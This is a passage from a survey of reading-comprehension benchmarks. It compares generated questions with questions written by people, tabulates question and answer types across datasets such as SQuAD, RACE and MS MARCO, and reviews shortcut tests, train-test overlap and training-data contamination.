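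Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, tested the approach on 12 question-answering datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, TriviaQA, BoolQ and MS MARCO. They took 100 passages from each, had models write new questions about them, and compared how 13 language models ranked on the original and new questions. With a mixture of questions from five generating models, Spearman's rank correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1, was 0.91 for multiple-choice questions but only 0.61 for open-ended ones.

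The results depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. For multiple choice, the correlation was 0.92 with Llama 4 Maverick and 0.25 with a much smaller Llama model. GPT-4.1-mini wrote such easy questions that every model scored near 100%, so the scores barely distinguished better models from worse ones. The researchers think the questions were easy because they included too much detail. One generated question asked only for the year of a French naval success, but also named the fortress, the island and the strategic purpose.

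This agreement is weaker evidence about reading than the list of datasets suggests, because the models answered without the passages. Another model had rewritten the human questions to make this possible. For example, it turned "What day was the game played on?" into a question that names Super Bowl 50, the stadium and the city. It also wrote the wrong answer options for most of the datasets. The study therefore compares new questions with heavily edited human ones, and tests what models know about the subjects of the passages.

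Both studies got high agreement under favourable conditions, with generated questions in the same format as the human ones and systems that ranged from weak to strong. Related work outside reading comprehension has found the same limits. *SciCoQA* (2026), which tests whether models notice mismatches between scientific papers and their code, reports a correlation of 0.94 between results on artificial and real cases, but recommends the real ones for measuring absolute performance. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) also found that rankings carried over from generated to human-written documents more reliably than scores did.

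### When real users ask something else

While building an assistant for a Warsaw university faculty, Kucia and Gawlik (*Beyond Benchmark Scores*, 2026) were able to compare generated questions with what users want to know. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and 89 students contributed 322 questions they had recently needed answered.

| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
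|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Different source documents needed | 165 | 53 |
| No single document to check against | 0% | 49% |
| Right document in the first five results | 82–90% | 53–55% |

Students typed questions like "Session end date?". The academic calendar covered a quarter of the questions that had a source document. About half of the students' questions had no source document, because they depended on live information or personal circumstances, or were too vague. A model that writes questions from documents will not normally produce these, so the generated set could not test whether the assistant refuses or refers a student to a person when it should.

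The source of the questions also affected which search system scored best. On the generated questions, the best of three set-ups combined keyword matching with neural search. On the students' questions, that set-up found the right document 52.7% of the time. The same software without keyword matching was faster and found it 54.5% of the time. The difference is only 3 of 165 questions, so it is better read as a tie than as a reversal. Even so, a developer who trusted the generated questions would have chosen a slower system that did no better on the students' questions.

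The students' questions are an imperfect standard, since people answering a survey may write less than people who need help. So many of the questions are also about the same few documents that always returning the five most requested documents would have scored 54.5%, as high as the best real system.

Length alone does not explain why generated questions are easier. Systems did better on generated questions both in CondaQA, where they were shorter than the workers' questions, and in Warsaw, where they were longer than the students' questions. Extra words give a search program more to match, but in a question about negation they also give a reader more to work through.

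### Better writers

Models have become better at writing questions since GPT-4-Turbo. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) had models write mathematics questions that other models then criticised. 18% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's questions survived the criticism, compared with 84% of GPT-4o's and all 44 of GPT-5.2's. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which concerns tests for conversational agents, found that more capable models tended to write better and more complex tests. Its automatic ratings agreed moderately to strongly with those of a person who rated 50 of the tasks.

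Fewer faulty questions would reduce the work of checking. But the generated DROP questions were easier even after the researchers had removed the faulty ones, so better validity alone would not make them as hard as the human-written questions. A stronger model may also write harder questions, but the models that have to answer them are improving too.

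## Which kinds of question and answer does each source leave out?

A benchmark can overstate a system's ability because its questions are too easy. It can also leave out whole kinds of question, and a high score is then no evidence of how well the system answers them. Some of these gaps come from the question source, and others from the answer format or from how the makers chose which questions to keep.

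### What the answers look like

Every answer in CNN/Daily Mail is a name. SQuAD's answers are more varied. Rajpurkar and colleagues used software to sort the answers in SQuAD's development set by grammatical form, and Trischler and colleagues followed the same procedure for NewsQA, so the two sets of figures are comparable.

| Form of the answer | Example | SQuAD | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper noun (a person, place or other name) | "ABC Sports" | 32.6% | 28.4% |
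| Common noun phrase | "property damage" | 31.8% | 22.2% |
| Date or other number | "19 October 1512" | 19.8% | 12.7% |
| Clause | "to avoid trivialization" | 3.7% | 18.3% |
| Anything else | "returned to Earth" | 12.1% | 18.3% |

About 84% of SQuAD's answers are names, noun phrases, dates or numbers. Clauses are five times as common among NewsQA's answers as among SQuAD's, although both benchmarks require answers to be spans of the text. This could be because SQuAD's question writers marked the answers themselves, while other people marked NewsQA's, or because news stories may contain more statements about what people did or said.

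RACE's options, which average 5.3 words, have no such restriction on form.

Bajaj and colleagues used a trained classifier to label each MS MARCO question by the kind of answer it calls for. The classifier labelled 53.1% of the questions as asking for a description, 26.1% for a number, 8.8% for an entity, 6.2% for a location and 5.8% for a person.

The difference between these percentages and SQuAD's is meaningless, because SQuAD's categories describe the grammar of an answer and MS MARCO's describe what the user wanted. "Property damage", for example, is a common noun phrase, but it could answer a question that asks for a description or one that asks for an entity.

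Categories with the same name also differ between MS MARCO and SQuAD. In MS MARCO, Bajaj and colleagues class "what is the capital of Italy" as an entity question, while SQuAD's software would probably label the answer, Rome, as a location. So comparing MS MARCO's share of location questions (6.2%) with SQuAD's share of location answers (4.4%) does not show which benchmark asks more about places. MS MARCO's figures also include questions with no answer, which SQuAD's 2016 version does not have.

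*JaQuAD* (2022) presents a Japanese dataset in which only 0.5% of answers describe a manner and 1.0% a cause. Annotators labelled its answers by hand as an object, person, date or time, location, manner or cause. The comparison with SQuAD is rough because the researchers inferred SQuAD's answer types from its question words, merged "what" with "which" and dropped the questions that fitted no category.

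### First words of questions

Dzendzik and colleagues counted the first words of 6.8 million non-cloze questions from the datasets they surveyed. Only 1.5% began with "why", 2.1% with "when" and 2.3% with "where", compared with 22.5% for "what".

The largest datasets dominate these totals, so the figures for individual datasets are more useful. A third of the questions begin with a word that calls for a yes or no, such as "is" or "does", but about 86% of those come from two datasets, one on patients' medical records and one on Amazon products.

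| First word | SQuAD | NewsQA | RACE | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | 43.4% | 44.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% | 15.5% |
| Which | 4.7% | 2.2% | 23.1% | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| Who or whose | 9.7% | 19.8% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 25.3% |
| When | 6.3% | 4.1% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 13.1% |
| Where | 3.8% | 7.1% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 10.1% |
| Why | 1.4% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| How, including "how many" | 9.4% | 6.8% | 7.3% | 16.9% | 6.1% |
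| A yes/no word | 1.2% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 7.9% | 2.6% |
| Anything else | 20.1% | 11.7% | 18.4% | 26.6% | 23.4% |

RACE has the most "why" questions of the five benchmarks, but its column covers only about half of its questions. Dzendzik and colleagues left out the other half because they are cloze questions, which give a sentence to complete, such as "The idea of using stamps was thought of by ___".

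Outside these five, "why" questions are most common in datasets about stories and everyday life. They make up about 12% of MCTest, 11% of a dataset on films and 34% of COSMOSQA. Stories may give question writers more motives to ask about than encyclopedia articles do. If so, the source of the documents explains part of the shortage.

MS MARCO and Natural Questions both come from search logs, but questions beginning with "who", "when" or "where" make up 48.5% of Natural Questions and 9.6% of MS MARCO. Natural Questions kept only longer queries that led to a Wikipedia page, and Wikipedia is a good place to look up people, dates and places. This filtering may therefore affect the mix of questions as much as what users type.

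Counting question words is also unreliable for search queries, because users may leave them out. Only 3.5% of MS MARCO's questions contain "where", although the classifier labels 6.2% as asking for a location.

Clark and colleagues found that "what" began 51% of SQuAD's questions and 30% of TyDi QA's English questions. TyDi QA had a larger share of yes/no questions (10% against less than 1%), "when" questions (14% against 8%) and "where" questions (14% against 5%). They describe TyDi QA's distribution as more balanced, which fits the idea that people ask a wider range of questions when they have not seen the answer.

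Their count covers only about 1,000 English development questions. Dzendzik and colleagues counted 14,378 from the training and development data and found that 20.5% were "when" questions but only 4.8% were "where" questions, close to SQuAD's 3.8%. The difference in "when" and yes/no questions therefore holds, but the difference in "where" questions may be unreliable. "Why" questions made up only about 1% of both counts, so hiding the answer from the writers did not lead them to ask more of them.

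### Questions about causes

Some questions about causes do not begin with "why". SQuAD has "What causes precipitation to fall?", and a search user might type "Can broccoli cause constipation?" In *CausalQA*, Bondarenko, Wolska and colleagues (2022) wrote rules to find causal questions and applied them to ten datasets. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 questions, the rules found 80% of the causal ones and had no false positives.

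Causal questions made up 48.0% of ELI5, 2.5% of MS MARCO, 2.3% of SQuAD 2.0, 0.6% of TriviaQA, 0.5% of NewsQA and 0.4% of Natural Questions. Fan and colleagues published a figure of 44.8% for "why" questions in ELI5, but the percentages in that row add up to 112%, probably because they counted some questions under more than one word. The rule-based figure of 48.0% confirms that the forum has a far larger share of causal questions than the other sources.

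Search users ask about causes too. When the researchers applied their rules to a commercial search engine's log, at least 5% of the questions were causal, twice the share in MS MARCO. But the MS MARCO share included only questions with an answer, and the researchers had removed 25,841 unanswered causal questions from five of the datasets. If nearly all of these came from MS MARCO, counting them would raise its share to about 5% too. The shortage of causal questions may therefore arise partly when editors look for answers, because a cause is harder to find in one short passage than a date.

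PAQ, with 65 million questions, is the only machine-written collection among the ten. Its makers trained a language model to write questions from examples in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD. Causal questions make up 1.2% of PAQ, which is within the range of those three sources. A model trained on existing benchmarks can evidently reproduce their gaps. A current model that follows instructions can write "why" questions on request, so whether its questions have the same gap depends on what its users ask for.

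### How much reasoning the questions require

Lai and colleagues paid workers to label the reasoning that 500 RACE questions required, and compared the results with published figures for three other benchmarks. They reported that 59.2% of RACE's questions required reasoning within or across sentences, a much higher share than in the other three.

| What the question requires | RACE | NewsQA | SQuAD | CNN |
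|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the same words | 15.8% | 32.7% | 39.8% | 13% |
| Recognising a paraphrase | 19.2% | 27.0% | 34.3% | 41% |
| Single-sentence reasoning | 33.4% | 13.2% | 8.6% | 19% |
| Multi-sentence reasoning | 25.8% | 20.7% | 11.9% | 2% |
| Ambiguous or unanswerable | 5.8% | 6.4% | 5.4% | 25% |
| **Either kind of reasoning** | **59.2%** | **33.9%** | **20.5%** | **21%** |
| Questions labelled | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
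| Labelled by | Paid workers | Trischler and colleagues | Trischler and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |

These figures come from three papers that used different methods. The CNN sample is so small that the true share of reasoning questions could plausibly be from about 14% to 30%, so the table cannot show whether CNN or SQuAD requires more reasoning.

The labelling rules also differ. When a question fitted two categories, Chen and colleagues chose the easier one and Trischler and colleagues chose the harder one, which lowers CNN's share of reasoning questions relative to NewsQA's and SQuAD's. The table's "single-sentence reasoning" category for CNN was originally called "partial clue" and covered questions that a reader could answer from hints such as a few shared words. These questions may require less reasoning than the inferences Trischler and colleagues had in mind, which typically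 draw on world knowledge.

CNN's many unanswerable questions also lower its shares of the other question types. Reasoning questions make up 28% of the answerable questions in CNN, 22% in SQuAD, 36% in NewsQA and 63% in RACE. Excluding the unanswerable questions moves CNN ahead of SQuAD, but RACE keeps its large lead.

Some outside evidence supports the labels. Rajpurkar and colleagues put 13.6% of SQuAD questions in the multi-sentence group, close to the 11.9% in the table. The audit by Zyrianova and colleagues also found little word matching in RACE's high-school exams, where Lai and colleagues' workers put it at 11.3%. RACE's lead over the other three is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

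The label "reasoning" also covers different tasks. In RACE it includes judging an author's attitude, summarising a passage and doing simple arithmetic, such as working out how many hours a park is open if the passage says it opens at 8 am and closes at 5 pm. Lai and colleagues do not report how common each task is.

### What the answer format rules out

A span answer has to appear in the passage, which excludes many reasonable questions. Four questions about the Harnwick passage show where the limit lies:

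- "Why did the council put off repairs?" works, because the passage contains "to pay for a new library".
- "How many times an hour does the ferry cross?" does not, because the reader has to work out the answer, three.
- "What is the passage mainly about?" does not, because no phrase in the passage sums it up.
- "Was the council wrong to build the library first?" does not, because it asks for a judgement.

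Fan and colleagues say that requiring answers to be copied from the text rules out most "how" and "why" questions. The library question shows that some remain possible if the author states the reason in one place, but an explanation that runs through several paragraphs cannot be a single span.

Changing a benchmark's format to allow other kinds of question adds them only if people ask them. TyDi QA and Natural Questions both accept yes and no as answers. About a tenth of TyDi QA's English questions are yes/no questions, but Natural Questions has very few.

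Multiple choice allows all four Harnwick questions, but the reader only has to recognise a good summary, not write one. Someone also has to write three plausible wrong options for every question.

A free-text format allows the same questions but requires the system to produce the answer itself. These answers are harder to score, so benchmark makers often accept a narrower range of questions to get reliable scores. Questions with no single correct answer are the most likely to be left out.

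In *A Non-Factoid Question-Answering Taxonomy*, Bolotova, Blinov and colleagues (2022) sorted questions that need more than a short fact into six kinds: requests for instructions, reasons, factual descriptions, comparisons, advice based on experience, and arguments on a debatable matter. Twelve participants wrote questions of each kind and rated how likely they were to get a useful answer. They considered debates, requests for experience and requests for reasons the hardest. The researchers found that the hardest kinds were poorly represented in the major datasets.

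The Harnwick forum post asks for people's experience of whether the ferry is reliable in bad weather. People ask search engines for opinions too, as DuReader shows. The labels that He and colleagues used for DuReader separate opinions from facts, but MS MARCO's five categories do not, so its published figures cannot show how many opinion questions it has.

### Coverage by source

The table summarises one benchmark per source. Where figures exist, "thinly covered" means less than about 5% of the questions. Other benchmarks from the same source can fill some of the gaps. For example, paid workers also wrote DROP's counting questions and SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable ones.

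| Question source and benchmark | Covered | Thinly covered | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that deletes names (CNN/Daily Mail) | Names of people, places and organisations | None | Descriptions, reasons, summaries, yes/no answers |
| Exam writers (RACE) | Details, reasons, main ideas, attitudes | Times, places, yes/no answers | Answers in the system's own words |
| Quiz writers (TriviaQA) | Names of people, places and things | Dates, numbers, causes | Long explanations, opinions |
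| Paid workers (SQuAD) | Names, noun phrases, dates, numbers | Clauses, reasons | Calculated answers, summaries, judgements, yes/no answers |
| Search users (MS MARCO) | Descriptions, numbers, names, places, yes/no answers | Reasons | The main idea or tone of a particular passage |
| Forum users (ELI5) | Causes and explanations | People, places, personal advice | Questions that nobody answered |
| Language model (PAQ) | Short phrases from Wikipedia | Causes | Answers that the text does not state |

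## Which sources let a system answer without reading?

A benchmark with many kinds of question may still let a system answer them without reading the passage properly. For example, a system that never saw the passages correctly answered 57.3% of the exam questions in RACE++. Researchers have looked for similar shortcuts in benchmarks from most other sources. Their results depended on the test they used as well as the benchmark, because each test detects only certain shortcuts.

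### How to run a partial-input test

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe four steps:

1. Choose the part of the input to keep, such as the question.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new system from scratch on the reduced training examples.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test examples.

The retraining matters because a system trained on complete examples may fail without the passage just because its training included no such inputs. A retrained system can learn any pattern in the part that remains. For example, if a benchmark's answers are always people's names, a system given only the Harnwick passage can correctly answer "Ruth Dale", the only person the passage names.

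With a current language model, researchers usually skip the training and ask the question without the passage. The score then shows what the model already knows or can guess, and is weaker evidence of patterns in the dataset.

### Question only and passage only

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran the test on five benchmarks. The systems of the time needed both a question and a passage, so they replaced the withheld part with uninformative text. Passage-only runs paired each passage with a randomly chosen question, while question-only runs used a passage of random words with the possible answers scattered among them. In the table, SQuAD scores are token F1 out of 100, and the others are accuracy.

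| Benchmark | Complete examples | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

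On Who-did-What, seeing the question added only 14.8 points to the passage-only score, although Onishi and colleagues had removed the questions that simple rules could answer. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the system had learned facts about particular people, since Who-did-What keeps their real names. CNN replaces names with codes, and seeing the question added 39.5 points there. The passage-only score on CNN was 38.3%, not far above the 30.5% from always choosing the most frequent name.

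On the verb and preposition questions of the Children's Book Test, the system did slightly better without the preceding 20 sentences. This system was weaker than the one used for the name and noun results, scoring only 35.0% on names with the whole excerpt, so a stronger one might have made some use of the earlier sentences. But people also gained little from them on prepositions, which suggests that the sentence with the gap is usually enough to answer the question.

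bAbI's simulated stories were even easier. A passage-only system scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks and 100% on one. On another task, a question-only system scored 91%, compared with 93% for a system given both passage and question. Evidently, when a program builds every story from a few patterns, the answer can be predictable from the passage or the question alone.

Kaushik and Lipton recommend that researchers publish partial-input scores for every new benchmark, but they worry that incentives discourage this. A paper introducing a dataset may have a better chance of acceptance if it leaves out results that make the dataset look easy.

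### Why SQuAD looks clean

Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD "an unusually carefully-designed and challenging" task, yet a program that counts the words shared by the question and each sentence finds the right sentence for 79.4% of its questions. Both findings are correct, because question-only and passage-only runs cannot detect a shortcut that needs both texts.

The question-only score of 4.0 was low partly because the system had to select its answer from a string of random words, whatever it knew about the subject. A current language model writes its answers freely, and could reply "gravity" to "What causes precipitation to fall?" without any passage.

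Feng and colleagues showed how far a partial-input test can mislead by planting an artefact that it could not find. They used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a system decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence, and the pair of code words determined the correct label:

| | B in second sentence | D in second sentence | F in second sentence |
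|---|---|---|---|
| **A in first sentence** | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
| **C in first sentence** | Contradicts | Follows | Neither |
| **E in first sentence** | Neither | Contradicts | Follows |

In the table of code-word pairs, each label appears once in every row and column, so a system cannot infer anything about the label from one code word. With both code words, it can look up the answer without reading the sentences.

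They then looked for a natural artefact of this kind in the unaltered data. BERT scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with only the second. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence to the second raised the score to 74.6%, so the system solved 15% of the examples it had missed with the second sentence alone. In one of these, the second sentence was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". That word would not be enough for a person to decide, but the system correctly chose "contradicts", apparently because children near cameras in the training data are usually smiling.

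A low partial-input score rules out only artefacts that lie in the part of the input the system saw and that this particular system could learn. For example, the answer options in SWAG, a multiple-choice test about what happens next in a situation, were selected so that simple partial-input systems would fail. BERT later scored 85.4% on SWAG with the context and 74.9% when trained and tested without the context.

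*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that a successful partial-input test doesn't show whether systems given the full input rely on the same cue. One way to find out is to change only the cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which concerns models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, describes moving a single cue within a record while leaving the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue.

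### Keeping only the first words of the question

A system may need the whole passage but hardly any of the question. One SQuAD question asks, "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The passage contains only one date, so a system can find the answer using only the word "When" from the question.

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, gave neural readers only the first words of each question in 12 benchmarks. They also checked how often the answer was in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. The table shows five of the benchmarks. Scores are token F1 for SQuAD, NewsQA and TriviaQA, ROUGE-L for MS MARCO and accuracy for RACE, so they are comparable only within a row.

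| Benchmark | Whole question | First two words | First word | Answer in the most similar sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.2 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 76.3% |
| NewsQA | 56.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 | 46.3% |
| TriviaQA | 49.3 | 18.5 | 12.5 | 20.5% |
| MS MARCO | 36.4 | 25.1 | 21.7 | 18.6% |
| RACE | 42.7 | 37.7 | 36.4 | 23.2% |

MS MARCO's score holds up well with only the first two words of each question, but this may be weak evidence about the quality of its questions. Search queries average about six words and often start with their subject, so the first two words of "barack obama age" give more information than "When did". On RACE, the reader did nearly as well with one word as with the whole question. With the whole question, it scored only 18 points above chance, so it was probably making little use of the question in either case.

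The last column better shows the effect of the question source. SQuAD's high figure is partly due to its short passages, which average five sentences. NewsQA and TriviaQA both have passages of about 30 sentences, yet the sentence most similar to the question contained the answer more than twice as often in NewsQA. NewsQA's question writers had read a summary of the article, while TriviaQA's had no document in mind.

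Sugawara and colleagues used the two checks to separate easy questions from hard ones. BiDAF's F1 fell from 77.2 on all SQuAD questions to 45.2 on the 15.7% they classed as hard. Some of that fall was inevitable, because one of the checks excludes questions that BiDAF itself could answer from two words.

### Removing and shuffling words

The later paper *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2019) tested BERT on ten benchmarks after altering their text in 12 ways. Each alteration removed the information that one reading skill depends on. If BERT still answered a question correctly, the question did not require that skill. A question that BERT missed did not necessarily require the skill, since a different system might have answered it.

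The most drastic alteration replaced every word with a code for its part of speech and a number. A SQuAD question about the person to whom the Virgin Mary appeared at Lourdes became a string of codes such as "@prep4 @wh2 @verb6". Each word had the same code in the question and the passage. After training on text in this form, BERT returned the three codes for "Saint Bernadette Soubirous".

| What BERT received | SQuAD (token F1) | RACE (accuracy) |
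|---|---|---|
| Complete text | 91.5 | 68.8 |
| Passage sentences in random order | 90.3 | 66.8 |
| Passage without function words such as "the" and "of" | 80.7 | 62.0 |
| Only the sentence most similar to the question | 68.5 | 52.1 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 59.7 |
| Every word replaced by a code | 61.2 | 26.1 |
| All words of the passage shuffled | 35.9 | 51.7 |
| Question reduced to its question word | 15.2 | 56.7 |

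BERT kept two thirds of its SQuAD score when codes replaced the words and hid their meaning. Its RACE score fell almost to chance, because the options rarely repeat the wording of the passage. Shuffling the whole passage lowered the SQuAD score far more than the RACE score. With no passage, BERT still scored 41.0% on RACE, without being retrained for that condition. A system therefore needs the passage to answer SQuAD's questions, but often needs little understanding of it. Many of RACE's questions require an understanding of words but not much of the passage.

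Reordering sentences, or removing pronouns or words such as "because", made little difference on either benchmark. Sugawara and colleagues conclude that most questions BERT already answers do not test complex reasoning. Because some alterations may leave enough clues for a good reader, they checked by hand 20 questions from each benchmark that BERT had answered correctly on the original text. When they shuffled all the words of the passage, they judged that a person could answer 30% of the RACE questions, while BERT answered 75%.

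One of these questions asked what readers can learn about the teacher Chris Ulmer. Although the passage was jumbled, BERT still chose the right option, that he praises his students one by one. It was presumably using clues in the options that a person would not notice, though 20 questions are too few to show how common this is.

### Choosing the main character

Some shortcuts come from the documents. Quoref, a coreference benchmark, takes its passages from Wikipedia, and about 40% of them are film plots. A plot usually has a protagonist and an article is usually about one subject, so a system may be able to answer by guessing the main character or subject without resolving the coreference.

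When Dasigi and colleagues trained BERT on the passages alone, it almost always answered with the name that appeared most often. Its token F1 was 29.3, compared with 66.4 when it also saw the questions. On the development questions, the answer was the first or most frequent name in 51% of the cases the complete system got right, but in only 12% of those it got wrong.

The figures show that the score depends heavily on a type of question where guessing works. They do not prove that BERT guessed the main character, since such questions could also be easier for a reader who doesn't guess. Quoref's makers also judged that 22% of a sample of 100 questions could be answered without working out what refers to what. For example, "Which city was bombed?" is answerable this way because Bristol is the only city the passage mentions.

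Quoref's filter did not prevent this because the filtering model had learned from SQuAD to match words, so it was not especially likely to reject questions about a film's hero.

### Questions that appear twice

Search users often want to know the same things, and quiz writers keep asking about the same famous people. If a benchmark's makers divide such questions at random into training and test sets, a system can be trained on questions worded almost the same as those in the test set.

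Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured how often benchmark test questions repeat training questions. They used versions of three benchmarks that supply no passage, so a system has to search Wikipedia or answer from memory. For 1,000 test questions from each benchmark, a program listed up to 50 training questions with similar answers, and experts marked any that asked the same thing.

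| Benchmark | Question source | Answer also in training set | Question also in training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Google users | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| TriviaQA | Quiz writers | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| WebQuestions | Search engine queries | 57.9% | 27.5% |

In a sample of 100 repeated questions, 81 differed by only a word or two, as in "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

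Lewis and colleagues then scored existing systems separately on repeated and new questions. The figures below are exact-match scores on Natural Questions.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, answer seen in training | New question and new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder, which reads 100 Wikipedia passages | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B, a large model answering from memory | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
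| BART, a smaller model answering from memory | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| A program that copies the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The copying program matched BART, although it cannot produce an answer that is missing from the training set. BART had apparently learned to do much the same. Fusion-in-Decoder did far better on new questions, so reading the passages clearly helped, but its overall score still overstates how well it would do on such questions.

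Repetition may not explain the whole drop. Lewis and colleagues note that common answers, such as countries and famous people, are less likely to be in the "new answer" group. Questions in that group may therefore be harder for reasons other than memorising. Repetition is also a smaller problem when makers split a benchmark by document, as SQuAD's did, because all the questions about an article are then in the same split.

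### What a language model may have seen before

Lewis and colleagues could compare the test questions with a known training set, but most developers of current language models do not publish the enormous collections of web text they train on. The material of nearly every benchmark is on the web. Exam papers are on school websites, and Wikipedia supplied the passages for SQuAD, DROP and Natural Questions. The datasets are free to download with their answers, and papers and blogs quote examples from them.

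A model's training data may contain a benchmark's passage, the fact that answers a question, or the question together with its answer. Any of these can let the model answer without reading the passage. Only the last is contamination, and the other two are ordinary knowledge.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search index for 46 terabytes of web text and looked for 24 benchmarks in it. They split each test item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and called the item "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings appeared somewhere in the collection. The share for SQuAD varied widely:

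| Collection | SQuAD | CoQA, a set of conversational reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile, from 2020 | 2.8% | 8.0% |
| DCLM-baseline, web text up to 2022 | 40.1% | 18.4% |
| First web crawl of 2025 | 2.7% | 7.4% |
| Second web crawl of 2025 | 33.0% | 8.8% |

For reading benchmarks, Xu and colleagues searched for the passages, not the questions. SQuAD's 40.1% thus means that many of its paragraphs appear on the web, which is unsurprising because other sites copy Wikipedia text. It does not show that the questions or answers are there too. The search also misses passages with small changes in wording, so the low figures do not show that a model has never read the articles.

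The evidence is more direct for exam questions. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, without passages. Xu and colleagues searched DCLM-baseline for the questions themselves and classed 27.7% as dirty. Across all the benchmarks, 82.6% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline appeared with the correct answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that six models' scores fell by an average of 7.0 points on 100 MMLU questions when researchers replaced direct wording with indirect references. Scores fell by 19.8 points each on law and ethics questions. The figures for single subjects are rough because the 100 questions were spread over six subjects, and an indirect reference can also make a question harder in itself.

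Finding a question on the web can show a risk that it raised a model's score, but measuring the effect requires testing the model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, found that models did worse on the multiple-choice questions they had memorised than on the others.

### Passages that contradict what the model remembers

The simplest way to test what a model already knows is to leave out the passage. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, did this with three benchmarks whose questions need facts from several documents. GPT-4o matched the reference answer exactly on 41% of HotpotQA questions without documents and 69% with them. Without documents, it scored 35% on 2WikiMQA and 27% on MuSiQue.

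Fang and colleagues treat a correct answer given without the documents as a sign that the benchmark has leaked into the model's training data, but the answer could equally come from general knowledge or a lucky guess. Whatever the cause, the answer is no evidence that the model used the text.

They also rewrote the questions so that the original answer no longer fitted. On HotpotQA, Claude 3 Haiku still gave that answer 40% of the time, GPT-4o 18% and DeepSeek-V3 13%.

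Finally, they changed the documents. A model found the sentences that supported each answer and rewrote them to say something else, for example by replacing "Dubai" with "Mars". A system that reads the new text should give the new answer. HotpotQA scores fell by up to 30 points, with DeepSeek-V3 losing the most. Rewriting the sentences around a randomly chosen answer caused a smaller fall.

These large drops overstate the effect of memory in normal use. Fang and colleagues chose the rewritten versions that most strongly contradicted the model's knowledge, and an absurd claim about a familiar place may confuse even a system that reads carefully. A rewritten sentence may also conflict with other documents supplied with the question.

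*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) avoided these problems by replacing the names, places, dates and numbers in its source texts with fictitious ones. The texts are the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, with 12 questions each. Rules kept the invented details consistent. For example, if an article reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the invented numbers must also add up. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people checked them. Almost half of the questions and answers needed correction.

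Nine models answered the original questions and ten fictitious versions of each.

| Model | Real passages | Fictitious passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%, a large relative increase even though the differences look small. On questions that needed reasoning and whose answers changed with the passage, every model lost 6.5 to 8.1 points. Familiar names and facts evidently make a text easier to reason about.

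Recalling the real-world answer explains very little of this. When the models got a fictitious reasoning question wrong, only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers matched the answer to the original. Tighidet and colleagues do not know what causes the other errors. They also found that the models did worst when about half of the names and numbers were fictitious and the rest real. This may help explain why Fang and colleagues, who changed facts but kept the subjects' real names, saw larger drops.

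Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026. On the evidence so far, familiarity somewhat inflates high scores on benchmarks of Wikipedia passages. But the recent models that Tighidet and colleagues tested still answered most questions about invented passages correctly, which they could not have done from memory.

### Shortcuts by source

| Question source | Typical shortcut | Test that reveals it |
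|---|---|---|
| Program that deletes words (CNN/Daily Mail, Children's Book Test) | Choosing the most frequent name, or filling the gap from its own sentence | Passage-only and question-only runs |
| Exam writers (RACE) | General knowledge and clues in the options | Removing the passage or shuffling its words |
| Quiz writers (TriviaQA) | Remembering a repeated question or a well-known fact | Separate scores for repeated and new questions |
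| Paid workers (SQuAD, Quoref) | Matching words and answer types, or choosing the main character | Replacing words with codes, adding a misleading sentence, or a passage-only run |
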